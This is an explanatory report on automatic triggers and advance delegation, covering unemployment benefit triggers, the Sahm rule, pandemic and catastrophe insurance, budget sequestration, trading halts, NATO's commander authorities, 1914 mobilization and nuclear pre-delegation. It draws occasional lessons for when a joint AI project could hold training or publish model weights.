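An observable condition saves governments from arguing about whether it has been met, but the CTBT shows that this isn't enough. The treaty enters into force only when 44 specified states have ratified it, which is easy to verify, but nine of them decline to ratify. Drafters therefore need to prevent any single party from controlling either the condition or the finding that it has been met. Where one party does control the finding, as with withdrawal, it can trigger the clause whenever it wants, so the clause does little to restrain a government that has already decided to leave.

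It also helps if each party can carry out the consequence alone. Once the escalator clause was triggered, the United States needed nobody's cooperation to order larger battleships. This favors clauses that loosen obligations, because governments rarely need persuading to use a freedom they asked for. Tightening obligations is harder because governments may have to act against their own interests. Under the Montreal Protocol, each government had to restrict its own industry, and the parties reinforced this with money for poorer countries and restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty. A halt in a joint AI project would also tighten obligations, and the government hosting the data centers would be best placed to refuse it.

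The gun clause also had a fallback, which the CTBT lacks. Japan had the same kind of veto over the 14-inch limit that nine states now have over the test ban, and Japan used it. The drafters had specified that the limit would then be 16 inches, so the parties still had a limit.

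## How have automatic budget and insurance triggers performed?

A treaty clause like the 14-inch gun limit is triggered at most once. Governments have far more experience with triggers in their own budgets, some of which operate every week. Insurers also use triggers to pay out, and stock exchanges use them to halt trading, when a number passes a threshold.

### Taxes and benefits that adjust by themselves

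Automatic stabilizers are taxes and benefits that change with people's incomes under laws already in force, so they support spending in a recession without a new vote. Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week, pays $200 in tax and keeps $800. If she loses her job and the state pays her half her old wage, tax-free, she has $500. Her earnings have fallen by $1,000 but her disposable income by only $300, so the rules have absorbed 70 percent of the shock. If her employer instead cuts her pay by $100 and her tax falls by $25, the rules absorb 25 percent.

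Actual benefit systems are usually less generous than this, because some workers don't qualify and states cap the benefit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*, the highest weekly payment in July 2025 ranged from $235 in Mississippi to $1,051 in Massachusetts. If the worker received $235 a week, the rules would absorb less than half of the loss.

*Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis* (Peichl, 2010) estimated that if everyone's income fell by the same proportion, taxes and benefits would absorb 38 percent of the loss in the European Union and 32 percent in the United States. For losses from unemployment, the figures were 47 and 34 percent. Lawmakers have changed many of the rules since then. The effect on the economy is smaller than the effect on incomes, because people save some of the money. A BNP Paribas note quotes an estimate that stabilizers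 could offset 13 percent of a fall in euro-area GDP, compared with a budget that holds taxes and spending at fixed levels. The figure is 27 percent compared with a budget that keeps both at a constant share of GDP, because spending would then fall as the economy shrank.

Automatic stabilizers leave governments to deal with most of a severe shock. By the end of May 2020, euro-area governments had added new measures worth about 3.25 percent of GDP, according to the European Central Bank (2020).

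These rules take effect for each person who loses a job, without anyone having to declare a recession. A mistake about one claimant costs a few hundred dollars a week. But when a program depends on a single statistic, an error in that statistic affects everyone at once.

### Benefits that switch on by statistic

American unemployment benefits usually last up to 26 weeks. Congress tends to vote for extra weeks in a recession, but not reliably, so a 1970 law created Extended Benefits, which automatically adds 13 or 20 weeks in any state where unemployment passes a threshold. Congress's temporary program lapsed five times during and after the 2008 recession.

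Every state must provide extra weeks of unemployment benefits when the share of insured workers claiming regular benefits averages at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and that average is at least 120 percent of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years. States can also adopt a trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate, which provides 13 extra weeks at 6.5 percent and 20 at 8 percent, provided the rate has risen enough compared with earlier years.

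The trigger for extended unemployment benefits switched on quickly in the pandemic. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) reports that it switched on in every state except South Dakota during 2020, then switched off too early in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had been receiving the extra weeks. Since 1980, the index that controls the trigger has excluded people who have used up regular benefits and moved to an extension. As people stayed unemployed longer, more of them dropped out of the count, which made the state's job market look healthier than it was.

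In Minnesota the official figure fell to 4.80 percent in December 2020, so the benefits stopped. In the final week, 25,302 people were receiving them. Bell and colleagues calculate that the figure would have been 7.41 percent and rising if it had included people on extensions. Congress soon provided more weeks of benefits through a temporary program, which spared many of these people the full effect.

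The requirement that unemployment be higher than in earlier years caused a different failure in California. The state's unemployment rate was 10.9 percent in May 2012, but its extra weeks of benefits ended because the rate was no longer high enough compared with previous years. Nearly 100,000 people lost payments. The requirement detects a worsening economy well, but states stop meeting it once unemployment has stayed high for a few years.

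When a state's trigger switches off, the extra weeks of unemployment benefits end for everyone at once, even for people who had weeks left. No state has paid these extra benefits since April 2022. Thirteen states had adopted the more responsive unemployment-rate condition only for as long as the federal government paid the full cost, and they let it lapse when that funding ended in 2021.

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a simpler trigger in 2019. Under the Sahm rule, a recession has probably begun when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its low for the previous year. Sahm wanted this signal to start direct payments to households, worth about 0.7 percent of GDP in the first year. Congress never adopted the plan, so the rule's performance as a payment trigger can only be simulated.

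In 2020 the rule would have been slower than Congress. The April unemployment figure triggered it, but the government did not publish that figure until May 8. Lawmakers could already see businesses closing and had approved direct payments to households on March 27.

In August 2024 the rule gave a false alarm. The July figures put the measure at 0.53 points, although the economy had grown at annual rates of 1.4 and 2.8 percent in the first two quarters and kept growing for the rest of the year. Under Sahm's plan, the Treasury would have owed households roughly $200 billion. Daniel (2024), in *This recession indicator is flashing red*, reported that Sahm herself said she did not think a recession had begun. One reason was that more people had started looking for work, which raises the unemployment rate even when employers aren't laying anyone off. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm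 Rule Trigger* notes that the rule is only a pattern seen in a small number of past recessions. The encyclopedia entry *Sahm rule* describes a calculation with less rounding that gives 0.49 points for the same month, just under the threshold.

A higher threshold would have avoided this false alarm but made the rule slower. The research group Employ America notes that people usually design such rules to avoid false alarms, so some risk of recession remains even when a rule has not been triggered. That makes the rules better for responding to a recession than for preventing one.

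A trigger also depends on someone continuing to produce its statistic. The United States has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because the government shutdown stopped the household survey and interviewers could not run it afterwards (O'Trakoun 2025, *Phantom Figures*). A law that relied on a three-month average would have needed a rule for the missing month. That summer, President Trump had fired the head of the statistics bureau, Erika McEntarfer, after a weak jobs report. McEntarfer said there was "no conspiracy" behind the missing month, Fortune (2025) reported. Even so, a government that dislikes what a trigger will do may find it easier to pressure the statisticians than to repeal the law.

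### Insurance that pays on a measurement

Parametric insurance pays when a measurement such as wind speed or rainfall passes an agreed level. This is quicker than ordinary insurance, where the insurer sends someone to assess the damage before paying, and it leaves less to argue about. The drawback is basis risk, the gap between the measured index and the real loss. A policyholder can suffer a disaster that doesn't trigger a payment, or receive money for one that did little harm.

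The World Bank's pandemic bonds were among the most ambitious contracts of this kind. The Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after Ebola had shown how slowly money reached poor countries in an epidemic. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through insurance contracts called swaps. Investors earned interest and would lose some or all of their money if a pandemic met the conditions. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these:

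- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the developing countries that the contract counted.
- At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
- More than 20 percent of all cases were confirmed ones.
- Cases in the developing countries were growing exponentially, according to an independent firm, AIR Worldwide.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
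|---|---|
| March 11 | The World Health Organization calls the outbreak a pandemic |
| March 23 | The 12-week condition is met |
| March 31 | The growth condition is first met |
| April 16 | Date of AIR's report that the growth condition was met |
| April 27 | The facility divides $195.84 million among 64 countries |
| September 30 | The last of the money has reached them |

The outbreak had far exceeded the conditions on cases and deaths before it met the others, according to the trade publication Artemis. AIR calculated growth from two weeks of data and then took three more days to report. When the outbreak met all the conditions, the world's poorest countries had 4,653 reported cases. By April 24, three days before the facility allocated any money, they had 35,195, according to the World Bank (2020).

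The $195.8 million payout was the maximum for a coronavirus and averaged about $3 million per country. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, so the insurance paid out more than it cost. Bondholders lost $132.5 million (ProgramBusiness, *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million*, 2020), and the swaps supplied the rest. But the money came too late for the early response the facility was meant to fund, and the World Bank did not renew the insurance when it ended in July 2020.

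The same facility had a cash fund that its small steering body could release by decision, and this fund paid out faster than the automatic insurance. It sent $61.4 million to fight two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019, with transfers made within days of approval. The second outbreak killed more than 2,000 people, but the insurance paid nothing because too few people had died in any neighboring country. The insurance was slow mostly because its conditions made a payout rare, which presumably kept the premiums down, so this case tells us little about whether a better trigger could have paid quickly.

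### Malawi and the Caribbean

African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, insures governments against drought. Its software uses satellite rainfall data to estimate how many people will need help. Malawi paid a premium of nearly $5 million for the 2015-16 season. The rains failed, and the president declared a national disaster in April 2016. About 6.5 million people needed food aid, but the software estimated that roughly 21,000 were affected, far too few for a payout.

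Investigators then found that many farmers had planted a faster-maturing maize than the software assumed, so its estimate of when the crop needed rain was wrong. The agency corrected the model and agreed in November to pay $8.1 million, which reached Malawi in January 2017, nine months after the president's declaration. Malawi received the money only because people overrode the index, and they could not have found the error from the rainfall data alone.

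The Caribbean's insurance pool, CCRIF, which governments founded in 2007, has been much faster. It aims to pay within 14 days of a storm or earthquake. Haiti received $7.75 million about two weeks after the January 2010 earthquake, and Jamaica received $70.8 million within two weeks of Hurricane Melissa in October 2025. These payouts cover a small part of the damage, and governments mainly use them to keep services running until larger aid arrives.

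Triggers can release money faster after a storm or earthquake than in an epidemic because weather agencies and seismologists publish a storm's track or an earthquake's strength within hours. Infection counts depend on testing, which poor countries had little capacity to do in early 2020.

Fast measurement doesn't remove basis risk, though. Jamaica also had a $150 million catastrophe bond, arranged by the World Bank, that would pay if the air pressure at a hurricane's center fell low enough as it passed. Hurricane Beryl damaged the island in July 2024 without meeting the pressure condition, so the bond paid nothing. CCRIF, which uses a different index, did pay Jamaica for Beryl. The bond paid in full when the far stronger Hurricane Melissa struck. A second trigger with different conditions can pay when the first misses a damaging event, but it also adds false alarms.

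### Cuts that nobody was supposed to want

The US Budget Control Act of 2011 contained a trigger that its drafters hoped would never fire, unlike insurance triggers, which are meant to fire when a disaster happens. The act told a committee of lawmakers from both parties to find at least $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion in savings by January 2012, automatic cuts would begin a year later to both the military spending that Republicans tended to protect and the domestic programs that Democrats tended to protect.

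Congress had threatened automatic cuts before. Phil Gramm co-wrote the 1985 deficit law, which the Supreme Court partly struck down in 1986. He told senators that the threat was meant to "force compromise and action", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act*. The threat failed in 2011, when the committee reached no agreement and the cuts became law by default.

In January 2013, before the automatic cuts began, Congress reduced the first year's cuts by $24 billion and postponed them by two months, to March 1. The cuts that then took effect totaled $85 billion for the year, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Laws passed in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019 raised the limits on the spending that Congress approves each year. The table shows the combined limits for defense and other programs, in billions of dollars.

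| Fiscal year | Original limits of 2011 | After the automatic cuts | Limits finally in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,066 | 973 | 1,012 |
| 2015 | 1,086 | 994 | 1,013 |
| 2016 | 1,107 | 1,015 | 1,066 |
| 2017 | 1,131 | 1,040 | 1,070 |
| 2018 | 1,156 | 1,065 | 1,208 |
| 2019 | 1,182 | 1,092 | 1,244 |

From 2018 on, the limits were looser than the ones Congress had set before the automatic cuts. Congress also spent nearly $2 trillion outside the limits over the ten years, mostly by labeling it emergency or war spending.

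The limits may still have restrained spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Were the Discretionary Spending Caps Effective?* (2023) notes that discretionary spending was lower in every year from 2012 to 2019 than forecasters had projected before the act. Lawmakers had to pass a new law to raise the limits, and they usually negotiated them for two years at a time. A trigger can influence negotiations even when everyone expects the parties to soften it, because it takes effect if they fail to agree.

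Another part of the act cuts programs that run without annual approval. For example, Medicare, the health insurance program for older people, loses 2 percent. Congress meant these cuts to end in 2021 but has repeatedly extended them, now to 2032 for most programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033*. Lawmakers often extended them in the same laws that raised the annual limits, using automatic cuts years later to offset the new spending. The cuts for fiscal year 2027 come to about $38 billion.

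Sequestration cuts also reach Extended Benefits, the program meant to support the economy in a recession. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Implementation of Sequestration under the Budget Control Act of 2011* (2026) reports a 5.7 percent cut in the federal share of those benefits this fiscal year and instructs states to make up the difference or amend their laws to pay less. Congress wrote the two triggers 41 years apart, and one now reduces federal funding for the benefits that the other activates.

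Congress has kept larger automatic cuts from taking effect. A 2010 pay-as-you-go law requires the president to order cuts if the year's running total shows that new laws have increased the deficit. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) explains that no president has had to do so because Congress keeps exempting laws from the total or resetting it to zero. The total would have required cuts of about $529 billion at the end of 2025, but Congress erased it that November in the law that ended the shutdown.

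In the United States, a cut of $38 billion takes effect every year, while one of $529 billion is canceled before anyone has to order it. The EU's deficit fines followed a similar pattern. Size is probably only part of the American explanation, because the smaller cut, of 2 percent, falls on hospitals and doctors rather than directly on voters. But legislators who can repeal a trigger by an ordinary vote seem to keep it only while its consequences are bearable.

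### Trading halts and the magnet effect

Stock exchanges use automatic halts to give traders time to think during a crash. Under the American rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20 percent closes the market until the next day.

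China introduced a similar rule on January 4, 2016, with thresholds much closer together. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day. On January 7 it reached the first within 15 minutes of the opening and the second about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

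Chinese officials blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to act as the market nears a known threshold and so push it there. Someone who might want to sell this afternoon will sell now if the market may be shut by then. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out this reasoning in a 1994 model, and Hui Chen and colleagues reached a similar result in a later paper, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, the prospect of a halt makes prices more volatile and the market more likely to hit the threshold.

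The magnet effect is hard to establish from a crash, because prices that have fallen 5 percent on bad news may well keep falling anyway. Chinese shares fell by about another 5 percent on January 11, when the rule was no longer in force. Exchanges that limit how far individual shares can move in a day provide better evidence, because researchers can study many cases of prices nearing a limit. In Taiwan, Cho and colleagues found in 2003 that prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of a similar effect at the lower one. In 2007 Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction instead of a long halt in trading.

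The American trading halts of March 2020 are also evidence against a strong magnet effect. The S&P 500 hit the 7 percent threshold on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, and trading resumed after 15 minutes each time. On March 16 the index closed down 12 percent, just short of the second threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded a year later that the halts had worked as intended and had helped calm the market. However, the group was judging its own industry's rules, and nobody can observe how the market would have moved on those days without halts.

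The length of the stop may explain much of the disagreement. In 2001 Ackert, Church and Jayaraman ran nine laboratory markets, some with no interruption, some with a temporary halt and some with a rule that closed the market for the rest of the session. The threat of a closure led participants to trade earlier. China's rule imposed a short halt, then closed the market if prices fell another two percentage points, so traders had good reason to hurry once the halt ended. In an AI project, managers who expected a capability threshold to bring a stop of many months would have a similar reason to rush their most valuable experiments through first. A hold of a few weeks would weaken that incentive.

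## What can NATO's commander do without a new political decision?

NATO, the defense alliance of 32 North American and European countries, makes political decisions slowly but sometimes has to act within minutes. Its members deal with this mostly by authorizing one officer, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), in advance to take certain steps on his own judgment. They keep other decisions for themselves. SACEUR, currently General Alexus Grynkewich, is by tradition an American who also commands US forces in Europe. According to NATO's *Allied Command Operations (ACO)*, he answers within NATO to the Military Committee, under the political authority of the North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat.

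### Consensus and Article 5

The Council decides by consensus rather than by vote, so any of the 32 governments can block a decision. For some business it uses a "silence procedure", in which a draft stands unless a member objects by a deadline. The procedure saves meetings, but every government keeps its veto because a single objection defeats the draft.

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one ally counts as an attack on all and obliges each to help the victim, but it doesn't trigger a fixed response. Each ally takes "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include force. The treaty also doesn't say who decides whether an armed attack has occurred. In practice the Council does, and it has done so once. On September 12, 2001, it declared that Article 5 would apply if the previous day's attacks on the United States had come from abroad, and on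 October 2, three weeks after the attacks, it confirmed that they had.

Governments might use the freedom Article 5 leaves them. In a 2015 Pew survey, majorities in Germany, France and Italy opposed defending another ally in a conflict, Stars and Stripes reported.

### Moving troops to the airfield

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NATO set up a "spearhead" force of about 5,000 soldiers. In June 2015, its defense ministers gave SACEUR the power to "alert, stage and prepare" troops so that they would be ready to leave once governments had decided, NATO Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg told reporters (Stoltenberg, 2015, *NATO Speeds Up Military Decision-Making and Approves New Advance Planning*). SACEUR could send soldiers to the nearest airfield on his own authority, but they could not take off without the Council's approval.

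The spearhead force normally needed about five days to get ready, or 48 hours if it was already on heightened alert. Stars and Stripes estimated that the new power could save a couple of days in an unexpected crisis, because troops could prepare while the Council met. The time saved is the length of the preparation or the debate, whichever is shorter. With a five-day preparation and a two-day debate, the troops leave after five days instead of seven. If the Council debates for a month, preparing early still saves only five days, and the troops spend most of the month waiting. Jonathan Eyal, a NATO specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, argued that the power would be meaningless unless governments also learned to decide faster.

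On February 24, 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council activated NATO's defense plans at the request of General Tod Wolters, then SACEUR, according to Radio Kraków. Stoltenberg said the plans gave commanders "some more authority within politically defined guidelines," according to the Daily Star's *NATO has no plans to send alliance troops to Ukraine*. The next day, Wolters announced that he was employing parts of the NATO Response Force, a larger pool that included the spearhead. Defense One (2022) reported that the spearhead, led by France, was ready to deploy within 48 to 72 hours.

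All 30 members at the time had to agree before NATO's commander could use the NATO Response Force, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *NATO Response Force activated for first time after Russia invades Ukraine* (2022). Their agreement put allied forces under a more unified command and made it easier to move them across borders, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation. It did not oblige any particular government to send soldiers. Lopez (2022) reported in *With activation of NATO Response Force, US military ready to provide forces* that the Pentagon said only that it was ready to provide forces if asked.

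A council that needs unanimity can therefore act within a day when its members are frightened enough. But this was an easy case, because the troops were going to allied countries that wanted them and were not being asked to fight. Governments had also had time to work out their positions, since Stoltenberg said that NATO had been warning of an invasion for months. Even so, the Council activated the plans only after the invasion had begun.

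### The plans of 2023

At their 2023 summit in Vilnius, the allies approved regional plans that divide NATO's territory among three joint headquarters. One covers the North Atlantic and the far north, another the Baltic region and central Europe, and the third the Black Sea and the Mediterranean (Ruiz Palmer and Simón, 2026, *Rebalancing NATO's Command*). A new force model sets out the forces governments should keep ready, reportedly 100 army brigades, 1,400 fighter aircraft, and 250 warships and attack submarines. In 2024 NATO replaced the Response Force with the Allied Reaction Force.

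These changes leave governments less to decide in a crisis, because they have already discussed which forces would go where and who would command them. The plans are secret, so outsiders can't tell exactly which permissions they contain. The Council still decides whether to send allied forces to war, and each government still decides on the use of its own troops (in some countries with parliament's consent).

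The force model also depends on pledges that governments can reduce. The United States cut its pledges in 2026, and RUSI's *NATO 3.0 to Emerge at Ankara Summit Amid Fragile Unity* says the reported cuts include a third of the F-15 fighters. Grynkewich said European allies had largely filled the gaps within weeks. That was possible in peacetime, but if a government withdrew its forces during a crisis, SACEUR could have too few aircraft to act, even with every permission he needed.

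### Shooting down drones

Airspace incidents leave less time for decisions than troop movements do. Since 1961, NATO has kept fighter jets on alert around the clock to intercept suspicious aircraft. SACEUR delegates this task to NATO's air command in Germany, which works through operations centers in Germany, Spain and Norway. When an aircraft must be intercepted, the responsible center decides which base will send the jets, according to NATO. The Council has already approved air patrols over Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, first in 2004 and then indefinitely in 2012, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Turkish Air Force took over the NATO Baltic air defence mission*.

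Permission to intercept an aircraft does not include permission to destroy it. Rules of engagement govern when forces may fire, and governments have usually set them for their own weapons. On the night of September 9, 2025, about 20 drones entered Poland over roughly seven hours, most of them from Belarus. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s shot down three or four of them, according to DroneXL (2026). The Dutch jets were under NATO command, as Grynkewich later told American senators (DefenseScoop, 2026). The pilots fired before the Council met the following day, after Poland had asked for consultations. On September 12 NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation that sent more aircraft and air defenses to its eastern members.

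NATO could already destroy drones without a new Council decision, at least when the country they were flying over agreed. But its air commander, Hinds, wanted broader permissions. In *Sense, Make Sense, Act*, Hinds (2026) argued that modern warfare is too fast for "burdensome political approval cycles" during an engagement, and that governments should adapt the rules beforehand. He also wanted to replace air policing, a peacetime mission of identifying and escorting aircraft, with air defense.

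The Baltic mission changed in this direction during 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 11, 2025 | Lithuania asks for an air defense mission |
| May 19, 2026 | A Romanian F-16 shoots down a drone over Estonia, the first shot in the mission's 22 years |
| June 8 | A French Rafale shoots down a drone over Latvia |
| July 8 | The allies agree on the change at their summit in Ankara |
| August 1 | The air defense mission begins |
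| September 15 | Italian jets shoot down a probably Russian drone over Lithuania |
| November 11 | Jets fail twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania |

Lithuania's request, reported by LRT (2025), took almost 11 months to produce a new mission. Governments could not have held the same negotiation with a drone already in the air, when a pilot may have to act within seconds.

Lithuania's president told reporters, including Andrius Sytas of Reuters, that the new mandate covers the destruction of "objects that pose a threat". Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* describes the authority to fire as passing from SACEUR through the operations center in Germany to the pilot. Estonia's defense minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that once the pilot has identified a threat and ruled out harm to people below, no restriction prevents "pressing the button". But each government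 may still restrict what its own jets do. The allies have not published the detailed rules, according to European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026).

The drones in May and June were suspected stray Ukrainian ones, so the mission's first shots apparently hit a partner's equipment. A stray armed drone is dangerous whoever launched it, but these cases show that a pilot may know little about who owns the target. In November the jets found a drone near the city of Kaunas. The new authority had removed the call to a minister, but somebody still had to judge where the wreckage would land, and the jets held their fire because the drone was over an urban area. They fired later and missed, and missile fragments fell in northern Lithuania, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026).

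### What still needs the Council

SACEUR may get forces ready, move jets and, within agreed rules, destroy a threat in allied airspace. He needs a Council decision to activate defense plans, deploy the high-readiness troops or start a new operation. Using nuclear weapons requires explicit approval from NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, to which every ally except France belongs, and from the government that owns the weapons.

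| Step | Who decides | Can the decision-maker take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Send jets to identify an aircraft | A NATO operations center | Yes |
| Prepare high-readiness troops | SACEUR | Yes |
| Destroy a drone that threatens allied airspace | SACEUR's chain of command, within national restrictions | No |
| Deploy those troops in allied territory | The Council | Yes, at some political cost |
| Send national forces into combat | Each government | No, once fighting starts |
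| Use nuclear weapons | The Nuclear Planning Group and the weapons' owner | No |

Some allies have been wary of even the early steps. Stars and Stripes reported in 2015 that Germany was reluctant to raise tensions with Russia and that Chancellor Angela Merkel was uneasy about American plans to store armored vehicles in eastern member states. France has objected to giving up control in a more specific case. *AJP-3.3*, NATO's manual for air operations, says that SACEUR directly tasks nuclear-capable aircraft in a nuclear operation, and France has recorded that it will not apply the provision.

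General Philip Breedlove, who was SACEUR in 2015, called the new power a logical step that let forces get into position to carry out a political decision quickly. His description suggests that preparing troops is separate from sending them to fight, which may answer allies who fear escalation. Eyal went further and wanted SACEUR to be able to deploy troops anywhere within NATO territory. He thought Russia would be less tempted to test the alliance if it knew that political disagreement could not stop a deployment.

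That answer holds if the Council is as free to refuse after the preparations as it was before them, and if the adversary does not mistake the preparations for the start of an attack. A brigade waiting at an airfield in western Europe meets both conditions fairly easily, but much larger preparations may not.

### Did timetables cause the First World War?

In 1914 the continental powers planned to mobilize by calling up millions of reservists and carrying them to the frontier on a fixed railway schedule. Russia began general mobilization on July 31, in support of Serbia against Austria-Hungary. Germany demanded that Russia stop, then mobilized and declared war on it on August 1. On August 4 German troops invaded Belgium, and Britain declared war on Germany.

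The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Time-Table* (1969) that railway schedules forced war on statesmen who had meant only to threaten one another. A conversation in Berlin on August 1, 1914, supports him. A telegram from London had wrongly suggested that Britain might keep France neutral, so Kaiser Wilhelm told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The year before, his staff had stopped preparing a separate plan for an eastern campaign.

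But mobilization did not have to lead to war. The Netherlands and Switzerland mobilized that summer and stayed out of the fighting for four years. Taylor himself recognized that the German plan was different. It required troops to attack the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days, before the rest of the army had assembled, so Germany could not mobilize and then wait.

Marc Trachtenberg argues in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) that leaders did not lose control and that they understood what mobilization would mean. Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilization on July 29, withdrew the order that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and approved it again the next day after his foreign minister persuaded him that war was unavoidable. On this reading, Russia mobilized because its leaders expected war. Fritz Fischer and his followers put more weight on Berlin. They think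 German leaders were willing to fight a European war and saw 1914 as a good time for it. If so, mobilization timetables affected when the war began more than whether it did.

Moltke's claim that the army could not be redirected east is also doubtful. Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the army's railway section, argued in a book after the war that the railways could have taken much of the army east within two weeks. The Kaiser did halt the planned advance into Luxembourg for a few hours, although a small party had already crossed the border.

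The replies are strong enough that the war in 1914 shouldn't be blamed on mobilization plans alone. The plans still did harm, because they gave each government less time to find out what the others intended. The German staff had also put calling up reservists, which was easily reversed, into the same order as invading a neutral country. Under NATO's 2015 rule, the commander can prepare troops and move them to the airfield, but flying them out requires a political decision.

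### Eisenhower's advance authorization

In 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower authorized American air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft, and in May 1957 he approved a broader authorization for senior commanders. The detailed instructions took until 1959 to write. The public learned what these arrangements contained mainly from declassified records that the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, began publishing in 1998.

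The authorization applied only if the United States or its forces were attacked and there was clearly no time to get a decision from the president or his successor. Eisenhower's reason for it was that a surprise attack on Washington might kill everyone entitled to order a response, and an enemy who expected this to prevent retaliation would have more reason to attack. He was still uneasy about the arrangement and, according to the minutes of a 1958 meeting, did not like having it in writing.

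In January 1961, McGeorge Bundy warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war if he could not reach the president, even if only because communications had failed. The arrangement remained in place under Kennedy, and Lyndon Johnson renewed it in 1964. By 1968 the instructions provided for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing after an attack on the United States, even a conventional one. The authorization had been in force in this form for years when Johnson's advisers reviewed it and judged it dangerous. That October he approved changes that allowed a limited response and ruled out answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

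No commander ever used this authority, which is some evidence that they took its limits seriously but weak evidence about the design, because the Soviet Union never attacked. The second half of the condition could be met by accident. In November 1961 an overheated motor at a single telephone relay station cut the lines from the headquarters of the US bomber force to both the air defense command and the warning radar in Greenland. A real attack might have had the same effect, so officers at the headquarters told bomber crews to prepare for takeoff. The crews stood down after a bomber crew already in the air confirmed that the radar station was intact.

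Preparing the crews was reversible, and the false alarm did almost no harm. The bomber force had a similar procedure for planes in flight. On warning of an attack, its commander could send them toward the Soviet Union without waiting for the president, but they had to turn back at a fixed point unless they received a coded order to continue, so they would return if communications failed. Under Eisenhower's authorization, a communications failure was instead one of the conditions that allowed a commander to fire.

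### Which steps can governments safely authorize in advance?

Reversibility is a good first test of what to delegate, but NATO doesn't apply it strictly. The allies delegate the decision to shoot down a drone, even though a pilot can't undo it. They can do this because the target is usually unmanned, the action is over allied territory, and the drone may hit someone if the pilot waits. The same permission would be much riskier against a crewed Russian fighter. In 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian bomber after what Turkey described as a 17-second violation of its airspace. A Russian airman died, and Moscow imposed economic sanctions. Moscow did not retaliate militarily, but Turkey could not be sure of that when its pilot fired.

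Governments have to consider how much of the harm they could later repair after a false alarm and after a missed threat. Alerting troops is easy to authorize because a mistaken alert only wastes fuel and disrupts sleep, while a late one may lead to the loss of territory. Nuclear use is the hardest case because either mistake could be catastrophic and impossible to correct.

A short hold on an AI training run is closer to an alert, since operators can usually save the model and resume later. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, is irreversible once other people have copied them. The members of a joint AI project could let its director impose a hold without asking them but require the council's approval to publish the weights. They would need to take similar care with the restart, because resuming a dangerous run may do harm that a second hold could not undo.

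## How far may a constitution let a government commit itself in advance?

The members of a joint AI project could agree that a hold takes effect without a council vote, but a court in one of their countries could then rule that its government had no power to promise this. Constitutions generally reserve lawmaking, spending and war for a legislature, but a trigger often lets an official or a foreign body decide whether its condition has been met. American courts have accepted laws with triggers since 1813 and have argued mostly about who may make that decision. Germany's Constitutional Court has been more concerned with how much control parliament keeps afterwards.

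### Laws that wait for an event

In 1809 Congress banned imports from Britain and France because both were interfering with neutral American shipping. The ban expired in May 1810, and Congress replaced it with a conditional one. If either country stopped violating neutral commerce, the President was to proclaim that it had. If the other did not follow within three months, the ban would revive against that country alone. President Madison proclaimed on November 2, 1810 that France had complied. Britain did not, so the ban on British goods returned on February 2, 1811. That month the brig *Aurora* reached New Orleans from Liverpool, and officials seized its cargo.

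In *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States* (1813), the claimant's lawyer argued before the Supreme Court that Congress had given a presidential proclamation the force of law. The government's lawyer replied that Congress had only specified what evidence would show that the condition for reviving the law had been met. The justices sided with the government in a few lines, seeing no reason why Congress could not revive a law "either expressly or conditionally".

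A constitutional trigger can evidently still be activated by mistake. Madison relied on a letter from the French foreign minister when he found that France had complied, but he was probably wrong, since France went on seizing American ships. In 1809 he had also proclaimed that Britain had complied, based on a deal with its envoy, and had to withdraw the proclamation when London rejected the deal.

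The Supreme Court explained the reasoning more fully in *Field v. Clark* (1892). A tariff law of 1890 let sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides enter the United States free of duty. If the President found that an exporting country was imposing "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable" duties on American goods, he had to suspend free entry for that country, though he could decide for how long. Duties that Congress had already set then took effect. The justices called him "the mere agent of the law-making department" because Congress had fixed both the condition and the consequence.

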